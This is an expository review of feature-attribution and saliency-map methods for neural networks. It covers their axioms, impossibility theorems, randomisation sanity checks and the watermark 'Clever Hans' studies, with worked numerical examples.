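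Class activation maps are exact attributions to the cells of a late layer, and so are HiResCAM maps if a single fully connected layer follows. Stretching these maps over the photograph makes them approximate attributions to pixels. Grad-CAM's cell scores are also exact for networks that end in global average pooling, but approximate for other networks. Sarpong and Commey therefore class the whole family as attributions to an intermediate layer. Attention rollout is even further from pixel attribution, because it traces how information could flow through the network instead of dividing up the target score.

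## Do the mathematical guarantees show which scores to trust?

Many attribution methods are based on axioms, which are conditions that the methods' inventors think any fair division of credit should meet. Sarpong and Commey explain that axioms are appealing because a claim that a method is complete is a theorem about the method, so it doesn't depend on a particular dataset. Deng and colleagues go further and treat the uniqueness of the Shapley value as strong support for its faithfulness. The theorems establish what a score measures, but they are much less help to someone who wants to act on it, because the axioms hardly constrain how a score relates to the model's behaviour near the input.

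### The main axioms

Let φi(f) be the score of variable i for model f, with the input x and the baseline x′ held fixed.

| Axiom | In symbols | A method that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | φ1(f) + … + φd(f) = f(x) − f(x′) | Occlusion, which can count a joint effect twice or not at all |
| Linearity | φi(a·f + b·g) = a·φi(f) + b·φi(g) | Guided integrated gradients, whose path depends on the model |
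| Zero for unused variables | if changing xi never changes f, then φi(f) = 0 | Shapley values with conditional draws |
| Symmetry | if swapping xi and xj never changes f, and xi = xj and xi′ = xj′, then φi(f) = φj(f) | Gradients accumulated along a path that moves one variable after another |
| Equal scores for equal functions | if f and g agree on every input, then φi(f) = φi(g) for every i | DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation |

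The literature often calls the zero rule "dummy" or "sensitivity", and the last axiom "implementation invariance".

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that three natural-looking stronger versions of the axioms lead to contradictions. One is completeness without a baseline. A model that always outputs 5 uses none of its variables, so every score is zero, yet the scores would have to add up to 5. Another is symmetry for variables with different values. For x1 + x2 at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, the other axioms give scores of 1 and 3, but this version of symmetry would require 2 and 2.

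A complete method also cannot follow a local zero rule, which would give zero to every variable whose small changes around the input don't affect the output. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when x1 passes zero, and x1 is −1 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Small changes to x1 around the input have no effect, so the local rule would give it a score of zero, but completeness requires a score of 1.

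### How two methods can both be unique

Shapley's theorem is about the table of outputs v(S), which lists one number for each set S of variables that are present. For any such table, exactly one attribution meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the output with all variables present minus the output with none.
- The scores for the sum of two tables are the sums of their scores.
- A variable whose arrival never changes the output scores zero.
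- Two variables score the same if they are interchangeable in the table, that is, if adding either one to any set without them gives the same output.

The proof breaks the table into pieces, each of which outputs a fixed amount when every variable in some group is present and zero otherwise. Variables outside the group score zero, and those inside it are interchangeable, so they share the amount equally. A variable's total score is the sum of its scores on the pieces, so only one set of scores is possible. In the earlier example, f = 2·x1 + x2²·x3 at (1, 2, 3), the table consists of a piece worth 2 for x1 alone and a piece worth 12 for x2 and x3 together, so the scores must be 2, 6 and 6.

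The theorem does not determine how to fill in the table. Fixed values, independent draws and conditional draws can produce three different tables for the same prediction, and each table has only one set of Shapley values. The conditions also apply to the table, not directly to the model. In the example of two variables that are always equal, the model f = x1 ignores x2, but x2 changes the numbers in the table when conditional draws are used. x2 can therefore score 0.25 without breaking Shapley's zero rule.

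Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a different list of conditions. This list still includes completeness, linearity and the zero rule, but adds two more. First, changing a variable's unit, say from metres to centimetres, must not change the scores. Second, if the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero, the variables must share the credit in proportion to their values.

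These conditions settle the scores of every polynomial, because any polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums. For the joint term of the example,

x2²·x3 = [ (2·x2 + x3)³ − 2·(x2 + x3)³ − 6·x2³ + x3³ ] / 6

In the first term, a change of units absorbs the factor 2, so x2 and x3 share the credit in the ratio 4 to 3.

| Term | Value at x2 = 2, x3 = 3 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
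| (2·x2 + x3)³ | 343 | 196 | 147 |
| −2·(x2 + x3)³ | −250 | −100 | −150 |
| −6·x2³ | −48 | −48 | 0 |
| x3³ | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Total divided by 6 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The result is the same 8 and 4 split that integrated gradients gives. Extending the argument from polynomials to other smooth functions requires one more condition. For example, we could require that if the output never falls as any variable moves from its baseline to its actual value, no variable gets a negative score.

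The two theorems do not conflict, because neither method satisfies all the conditions in the other's theorem. Integrated gradients gives x2 and x3 different scores although they are interchangeable in Shapley's table. Shapley values break the proportional rule. For (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, the rule gives scores of 9 and 18, while the Shapley values are 10 and 17. A user who prefers one method because of its uniqueness theorem therefore needs a reason to prefer that theorem's conditions.

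Even the shared axioms hold only under certain conditions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the original completeness claim for integrated gradients is false in general. For a model with kinks, they require a limit on its steepness and a gradient at almost every point on the line from baseline to input. The function max(x1, x2) fails the gradient condition between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the whole line runs along the kink. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so two networks that both compute this maximum can get opposite attributions. Computing it as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, while computing it as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1.

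### Attempts at one framework

If the axioms do not single out a method, a common framework might still show how the methods differ. Covert and colleagues provide one for removal methods, based on the three differences mentioned earlier. A shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), adds that every such method relies on a set function, a table like v(S), for a single prediction or a whole dataset. If occlusion, LIME and SHAP remove variables in the same way, they can therefore use the same table and differ only in how they summarise it. The framework does not cover methods that use gradients instead of removing variables.

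*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) takes a broader approach, treating an attribution as an approximation of the model. The analyst picks a class of simple functions, a neighbourhood of the input and a measure of error, and the explanation is the function in that class that fits the model best in that neighbourhood. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem about the largest error each function in the class makes over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least as big as the smallest of these.

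For example, suppose the model is z² for z between 0 and 2, and the explanations are straight lines. The tangent at z = 1 is off by at most 0.01 for inputs within 0.1 of that point, but by 1 at z = 0 and z = 2. Every straight line, however accurate near z = 1, is off by at least 0.5 somewhere in the range. The proof chooses a neighbourhood around the input large enough to include the point where the explanation is worst. If the model is itself a straight line, the guaranteed minimum error is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

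Taimeskhanov and Garreau start from very simple models. With two variables between 0 and 1, these are functions that output 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. If x1 lies within the rectangle's range, they give it a score equal to the rectangle's length along the x2 axis. They reason that when the rectangle covers nearly all values of x2, the prediction depends almost entirely on x1. Sums of many small rectangles can approximate any continuous model, and by linearity, their scores add up. As the rectangles shrink, the total score approaches the average over the other variable described earlier. Scoring the rectangles differently leads to other methods, including averages over conditional draws.

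The step to the limit needs one more assumption, that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores. Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy it because they are weighted sums of finitely many outputs, but integrated gradients does not. For example, adding 0.01·sin(10,000·(x1 − x2)) to a model changes its outputs by at most 0.01, but at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it adds 100 to the integrated gradients score of x1 and subtracts 100 from that of x2.

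Sarpong and Commey describe the whole field of attribution methods using the four choices listed earlier and a fifth, the baseline. They also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. In their view, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The question becomes well-posed when the user wants to know something specific about the model, such as whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of getting a loan.

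### Can a score show how the model behaves nearby?

Bilodeau and colleagues study questions of this kind for a user who has one input, one variable and a small range around its value. The user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model in that range, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". They see only the attribution and apply some rule to it, which may be partly random. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its success rate for each description, taking the worst case over all models that fit that description. The two rates add up to 100% for a user who ignores the attribution and either flips a coin (50% and 50%) or always answers "rises" (100% and 0%).

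Their theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can push this sum above 100%. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the table of axioms. It covers only models that are sums of one-variable functions, and requires each variable to get the score that its own function would get. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the input, and at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the small range in question.
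- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either description inside the small range and consist of two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units are rich enough if both descriptions are themselves made of straight pieces.

An example with one variable shows the idea of the proof. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0).

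| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4z up to z = 0.5, then 3 − 2z | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 − 5z up to z = 0.5, then z | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The second model rises to 2 at z = 0.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at the input. It gets the same score as the first, though near the input the first rises and the second falls. The first and third models are identical near the input but get scores of opposite sign. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, the class contains a model that has both. One can construct it by changing the function's slope far from the input until the difference between its outputs at the input and the baseline matches the score.

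Each score in the table correctly gives the difference from the baseline. But a positive score is not a reason to raise the variable, and a zero score does not prove that the variable has no effect.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods, but two later papers misreport it as a limit on which axioms a method can satisfy. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves prove that SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth models.

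It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how common the failures are. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this for a very simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution and the input set to 1. For a range of baselines, the score's sign differed from the slope's in a quarter to a half of the models.

### The tests on eight datasets

Attribution scores might still be more reliable on real networks than the theorem implies. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as wine, credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were image collections. For 20 test examples per dataset, the researchers moved one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. These measurements showed whether raising the variable increases the output more than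 lowering it, and whether the output is unusually responsive to the variable. The researchers then tried to answer both questions from the attribution scores, using many different thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to chance. The image tests used single pixels, so they are weak evidence about scores for larger regions.

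The poor result on whether to raise or lower a variable comes partly from treating a high score as a sign that raising the variable would help. For example, if f = 3x and the baseline is 0, the average of the rescaled data, the score at x = −1 is −3. By this rule, x should not be raised, although raising it always increases the output. The rule can fail like this even for a linear model, where dividing the score by the difference between x and the baseline would give the correct slope of 3. Integrated gradients generally did better with each variable's minimum as the baseline, and this difference is then never negative. People do read the sign of a score as advice, and the experiment is good evidence against doing so, but it is weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information.

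Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing whether a variable matters within some range by running the model on randomly chosen values from that range and checking whether the output changes. If the model's steepness has a known limit, each run reduces the chance of missing an effect by a constant factor. Such a limit does not make complete and linear methods reliable.

The drawback is that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect an output change of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This assumes that the pixels change by up to 5% and that the model's output never changes by more than its input does.

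### What the user has to know about the model

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient does describe any differentiable model close enough to the input, but the user may not know how close that is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for tabular data. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that the prediction alone does not rule out.

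By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if a bound limits how steep the functions can be. A function can have any allowed slope at the input and then bend immediately, keeping the same values at all the sampled points. Gradients become informative if the rate at which the slope can change is also limited. SHAP with independent draws is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. A deep tree can match any finite sample using tiny leaves that don't affect the SHAP scores, while a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, too few to do this for a large sample.

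SHAP also fails this standard for sums of one-variable trees of unlimited depth, even though it recovers each variable's contribution exactly for such models. The user cannot infer anything definite about other inputs from a correct contribution at one input if the model may do anything at those other inputs. No finite number of explanations solves this problem.

The standard is strict because it is based on what a user can exclude with certainty, and real models are seldom as extreme as the worst case. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can serve as rough guides when developers explore data or debug code. For high-stakes uses, they recommend supplying information about the model's complexity along with the scores. They consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

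### Advice that has to jump

A person refused a loan may want to know what to change to get approved, which the literature calls *recourse*. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. Providing recourse here means that the scores, read as a direction of change, point towards an improvement the person can reach, whenever there is one. Robustness, in a common sense that the paper adopts, means that the scores change continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice.

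The conflict appears even for f(x) = x². Suppose everyone can change x by at most 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. People with x below −0.75 can succeed only by lowering x, so they need a negative score, while people above 0.75 can succeed only by raising it and need a positive score. Between these values, either direction works. A continuous score that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in that range, and a person there can't tell from the score which way to move, even though either way would work. SmoothGrad, for example, returns 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

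Fokkema and colleagues also tested an automatic check that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all produced flat maps, even though darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable.

This result applies to every method that returns one list of scores, whether or not the method is complete. But it holds only for some models, and the two demands conflict where the best direction switches. Pointing to the nearest input with a favourable decision meets both demands if all such inputs form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), as they do for a linear classifier. For other models, a method could report all the directions that work instead of a single one. Where that is not possible, Fokkema and colleagues would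 give up robustness first, because recourse is meant to help the person.

### Rankings when variables are correlated

Analysts also use attribution to rank variables by importance, often by averaging the size of each variable's SHAP scores over a dataset. When two variables are *collinear*, meaning strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and an equally accurate one that relies more on the second. In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of such variables can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides every pair, not that the scores add up.

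The four-line proof starts with a complete ranking, which must put one of the two variables first, say income. A stable ranking keeps income first for every model. But some model relies more on the debt ratio, and for that model the ranking is unfaithful. The proof depends mainly on the premise that training can produce both orders. Caraker and colleagues show that this premise holds when the training procedure treats the two variables alike and almost never gives them exactly equal importance, in which case each order occurs half the time. Reversals can be rarer when one variable has a real advantage.

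Their remedy is to train many models, average the importance scores and report a tie where the variables cannot be separated. With 25 models or more, the order of a pair of variables changes in fewer than 1% of cases. They present this as giving up only completeness, but it also gives up faithfulness as they define it, because the ranking must reproduce every difference in a model's scores and a tie does not. The remedy works only if "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses a model's order.

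Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. It matters most to someone who treats the ranking as a fact about the world, but it does not make a single model's scores wrong.

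## Does a heatmap show what the model has learned?

Developers often want a heatmap to show what a model learned in training, such as whether a classifier recognises horses or something that happens to appear with them. This requires more than dividing the target score fairly among the input variables. One well-known case suggests that heatmaps can show what a model learned, but later experiments found that some heatmaps hardly change when the model does, and that a watermark can receive high attribution whether or not it helped the model during training.

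### The horse and the watermark

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses accurately, but for some photographs the network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map concentrated on a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

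The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector prediction from "car" to "horse". The heatmap suggested where to edit, but the edits were needed to prove that the classifier relied on the tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was reading its questioners' faces and failed when it could not see them. The tag is a *spurious feature*, one that occurs with the right answer in the training data but should not determine it.

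Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar maps. It sorted the horse maps into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures. It also exposed a fault in the deep network that they had missed when inspecting maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

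### Randomising the model

If a heatmap shows what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

- *Random weights*: they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing trained remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time.
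- *Random labels*: they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The experiments used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared pairs of maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was calculated once with the scores' signs kept and once with absolute values. Two other measures compared the maps' visible structure.

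| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially in both tests |
| Grad-CAM | Changed in both tests |
| Guided backpropagation | Stayed almost the same with random weights; still highlighted most of the digit with random labels |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained visible |

The gradient and Grad-CAM therefore passed, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Part of this result was wrong because a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. In their own test, the maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated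 the weight test and found that DeepLIFT and methods with unmodified gradients respond to random weights.

Gradient times input still shows the object's outline when the gradients are random, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. Gradients of 3, −2, 1 and −4 give scores of 0, 0, 1 and −4. Random gradients of −1, 5, −2 and 3 give 0, 0, −2 and 3. The signs are reversed, but only the last two pixels have nonzero scores in either map, so anyone who looks only at absolute values would see the same object in both.

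Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a model. Its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap can easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird, but an edge detector would draw that outline too.

### Why some maps ignore the later layers

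Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that in a network with one convolutional layer, many filters and random weights, this makes the heatmap approximately a copy of the image, whichever class the user asks about.

For example, suppose a patch has just two numbers, (1, 0), and eight filters point in evenly spaced directions, like the points of a compass. ReLU switches on only the filters that point to the same side as the patch, which are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Their sum is (2.4, 0), which has the same direction as the patch. The backward pass adds up these filters, each multiplied by a signal from the layer above. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals, so with enough filters the sideways parts cancel and the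 patch reappears. The plain gradient also keeps negative signals, so the filters are added with random signs and the result is noise.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation copies only part of the image. Nie and colleagues argue that the trained filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, and that guided backpropagation reproduces the rest. They altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the network VGG16 then classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed drastically, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. They also show that deconvolution behaves like guided backpropagation in networks with max-pooling layers.

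Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for the alpha-beta rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. With α = 1 and β = 0, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in non-negative shares. Suppose that in every layer, unit 1 passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while unit 2 passes 40% and 60%. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on unit 1, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on unit 2.

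| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.44 |

Each layer removes 70% of the remaining difference, so after a few more layers the two maps are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of non-negative steps converge in this way under fairly general conditions. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each unit passed 150% of its relevance to the unit directly below and −50% to the other, the difference would double in every layer.

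They tested 200 ImageNet photographs on VGG16 and ResNet-50. The converging methods produced almost the same map for the correct class and for a random one. Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because its positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. The basic relevance rule also passed, but it amounts to gradient times input. A common compromise uses the epsilon rule in the final layers and an alpha-beta rule below. With this combination in VGG16, changing the class brightened or darkened whole areas of the map but did not change the details within them.

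Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why users had overlooked the fault. Users can easily blame the network for an odd map, and most test photographs contain a single object, so there is no second class to compare. For some uses, it may not matter much that a map ignores the later layers, for example when simple local features of a brain scan are enough to predict a disease. The horse classifier with the watermark was not a deep network, so the convergence result does not directly discredit its map.

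In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the image-copying proof to the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, using weaker assumptions about the random weights. They conclude that such maps show the information a network takes from the image instead of scoring the pixels. If so, the maps may still help in studying what passes through the early layers, but they are not attributions of the target score.

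### Are the randomisation tests fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. For example, if a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network should use the digit, and a random network that preserves the image would highlight it too. Similar maps from the two networks would then be no evidence against the method.

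Researchers have tested whether heatmaps show what a network has learned by building tasks in which the trained network has something to ignore. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, each picture joined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's heatmaps highlighted the relevant photograph, while those of a network with random weights highlighted both.

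These examples show that guided backpropagation does depend on the model. They are compatible with the theory, since training can change the early filters, which affect the map. But Yona and Greenfeld compared maps from different networks. They did not test whether one network's map changes with the class, the test on which guided backpropagation does worst.

Another objection, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to Binder and colleagues (2023), is that randomising a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of its activations, so parts of the image that produced large activations continue to contribute strongly. Even a good method should therefore produce somewhat similar maps before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that randomisation tests rank methods differently from tests that remove high-scored pixels. Zheng and colleagues report that other critics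 showed that the results depend on how the maps are processed before they are compared.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But a map that stays the same when the user asks about a different class is still faulty. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose maps don't depend on that model. They worry that the test is too weak to distinguish among the many methods that pass it.

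The weight-randomisation test is easy to pass. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so randomising the weights has to change it. A method that scrambled the weights into noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between the maps of a new vision transformer before and after randomisation. It concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

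### Suppressors: a mistake or a correct report?

A heatmap can reflect the model accurately and still mislead someone looking for spurious features. In the earlier example, where x1 is a signal plus noise and the suppressor x2 is the noise alone, the best model is x1 − x2, so x2 gets a score although it carries no information about the signal by itself. The same can happen in photographs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that a translucent watermark alters the part of the animal it covers. A good classifier may use the watermark's pixels to undo that change, even if watermarks are equally common on cats and dogs.

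The score is correct as a description of the model. With the earlier inputs of 6 and 5, the output is 1, and replacing x2 with zero would raise it to 6. But treating x2 as a shortcut and removing it would be a mistake. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 and the signal is either 1 or −1, the sign of x1 alone gives the right answer only 58% of the time, while the full model is always right.

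Clark and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a variable counts as important only if it is statistically associated with the right answer. The popular attribution methods fail this standard. It is sensible for finding shortcuts, but not for predicting how a model will respond to an edited input, where leaving out x2 would be a mistake. Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to this kind of mismatch between what the user wants to know and what the method measures.

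A developer can resolve part of the difficulty by checking how the highlighted variable relates to the labels. A watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats can help predict the class by itself, but one that is equally common in both classes cannot. The heatmap does not show these frequencies. Even this check is incomplete, because a variable with no association of its own may still be informative in combination with others, as x2 is with x1.

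### The watermark case under controlled conditions

Clark and colleagues then asked whether the watermark in the horse photographs scored highly because the classifier had learned to rely on it. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained the same kind of convolutional network under three conditions:

- *Confounded*: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
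- *Balanced*: half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class.
- *No watermark*: the networks never saw the watermark in training.

The next table confirms that the networks learned different things. It gives the probability that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
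|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced images | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Images without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network did best where the watermark was informative and lost much of its accuracy where it was not. An attribution method that reveals shortcuts should therefore give the watermark a much higher score in the confounded condition than in the balanced one.

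The researchers produced heatmaps for every test photograph with and without the watermark, and measured

relative importance = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all pixels)

using absolute values throughout. The watermark covered about 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means that it received about 24% of the total score. The five methods included Gradient SHAP, which combines integrated gradients with random sampling. For comparison, Clark and colleagues also treated the output of an edge detector, the Laplace filter, and the raw photograph as if they were heatmaps. The first three columns of numbers give the average ratio for photographs with the watermark. The last two give R², the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains.

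| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark | Watermark present or absent in the test image | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| Relevance propagation, alpha-beta | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |
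| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | 0% |
| Raw photograph | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51% | 0% |

Without the watermark, the same area had a ratio of 1.0 to 1.2 for all five methods. So adding the watermark raised the score substantially in every condition, and whether it had been a useful clue in training made little difference. The edge detector, which does not use the networks, gave the watermark about as much weight as most of the methods did in the balanced condition. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between photographs.

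All five methods scored the watermark slightly higher in the confounded condition than in the balanced one, a difference too consistent to be chance. However, the highest scores came from networks trained on images without watermarks. Across all three conditions, training explains between 8% and 31% of the variation in scores. But a developer who sees a bright watermark in one heatmap cannot tell whether the network learned to use it as a shortcut, learned to compensate for it, or was trained without watermarks.

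### Brightness and the zero baseline

Clark and colleagues attribute the scores mainly to *salience*, meaning high pixel values and sharp contrasts. To separate these two properties, they reversed the colour code so that 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The photographs looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but the bright watermark consisted of low numbers. With Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area. Integrated gradients showed the same effect in two of the three conditions. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark more weight, as the edge detector did.

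The reversal is consistent with the formulas. Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, here zero, and the epsilon rule is close to gradient times input. Both give more weight to pixels with large values, whatever colour those values represent. For these methods, the apparent preference for striking objects comes partly from the baseline problem described earlier, and another baseline might change it.

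In a second experiment, the researchers altered the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles, 15,000 of each. In the confounded condition, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Four of the methods gave the brightness values more importance in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the model had been trained. Deconvolution instead gave brightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only when brightness had been a clue in training. A developer would want this behaviour, though deconvolution largely reproduces the image.

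### How far the watermark result reaches

The data from Clark and colleagues support the conclusion that these scores do not reliably separate informative watermarks from uninformative ones. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that the attributions depend largely on the test image and not on the model. The study compares the scores with the watermark's role in training, not with its effect on each prediction. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on test images that had them, so the watermark evidently affected their output, and a high score for it may have been correct. In the balanced condition, the networks may have used the watermark as a suppressor.

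Taking absolute values also removes information that might have distinguished the conditions. A watermark whose pixels consistently count towards "dog" looks the same as one with some pixels counting towards it and others against. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights, the signs of the integrated gradients scores changed more than their magnitudes. Comparing signed scores might therefore have revealed a larger effect of training.

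The results also depend on the choice of methods. The study leaves out Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, occlusion and LIME, and uses default settings and one type of network. Deconvolution was already known to copy much of the image. The alpha-beta rule was already known to converge, although the version tested here used some negative shares. The researchers also did not control the evidence in the animals themselves, and in some photographs that evidence may have scored higher than the watermark.

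The original horse case is better supported than the general claim drawn from it. Salience cannot easily explain why the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider while the Fisher vector map highlighted the tag, although the two models also differed in ways other than what they had learned. More importantly, cutting and pasting the tag changed the predictions. A developer who finds a bright watermark on a heatmap can run the same test, which needs only a few edited images and does not depend on the attribution method being right.

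### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, since many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against results from these random networks.

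The test works as follows. The analyst chooses a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, then calculates it for the trained network and for B random networks of the same design. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

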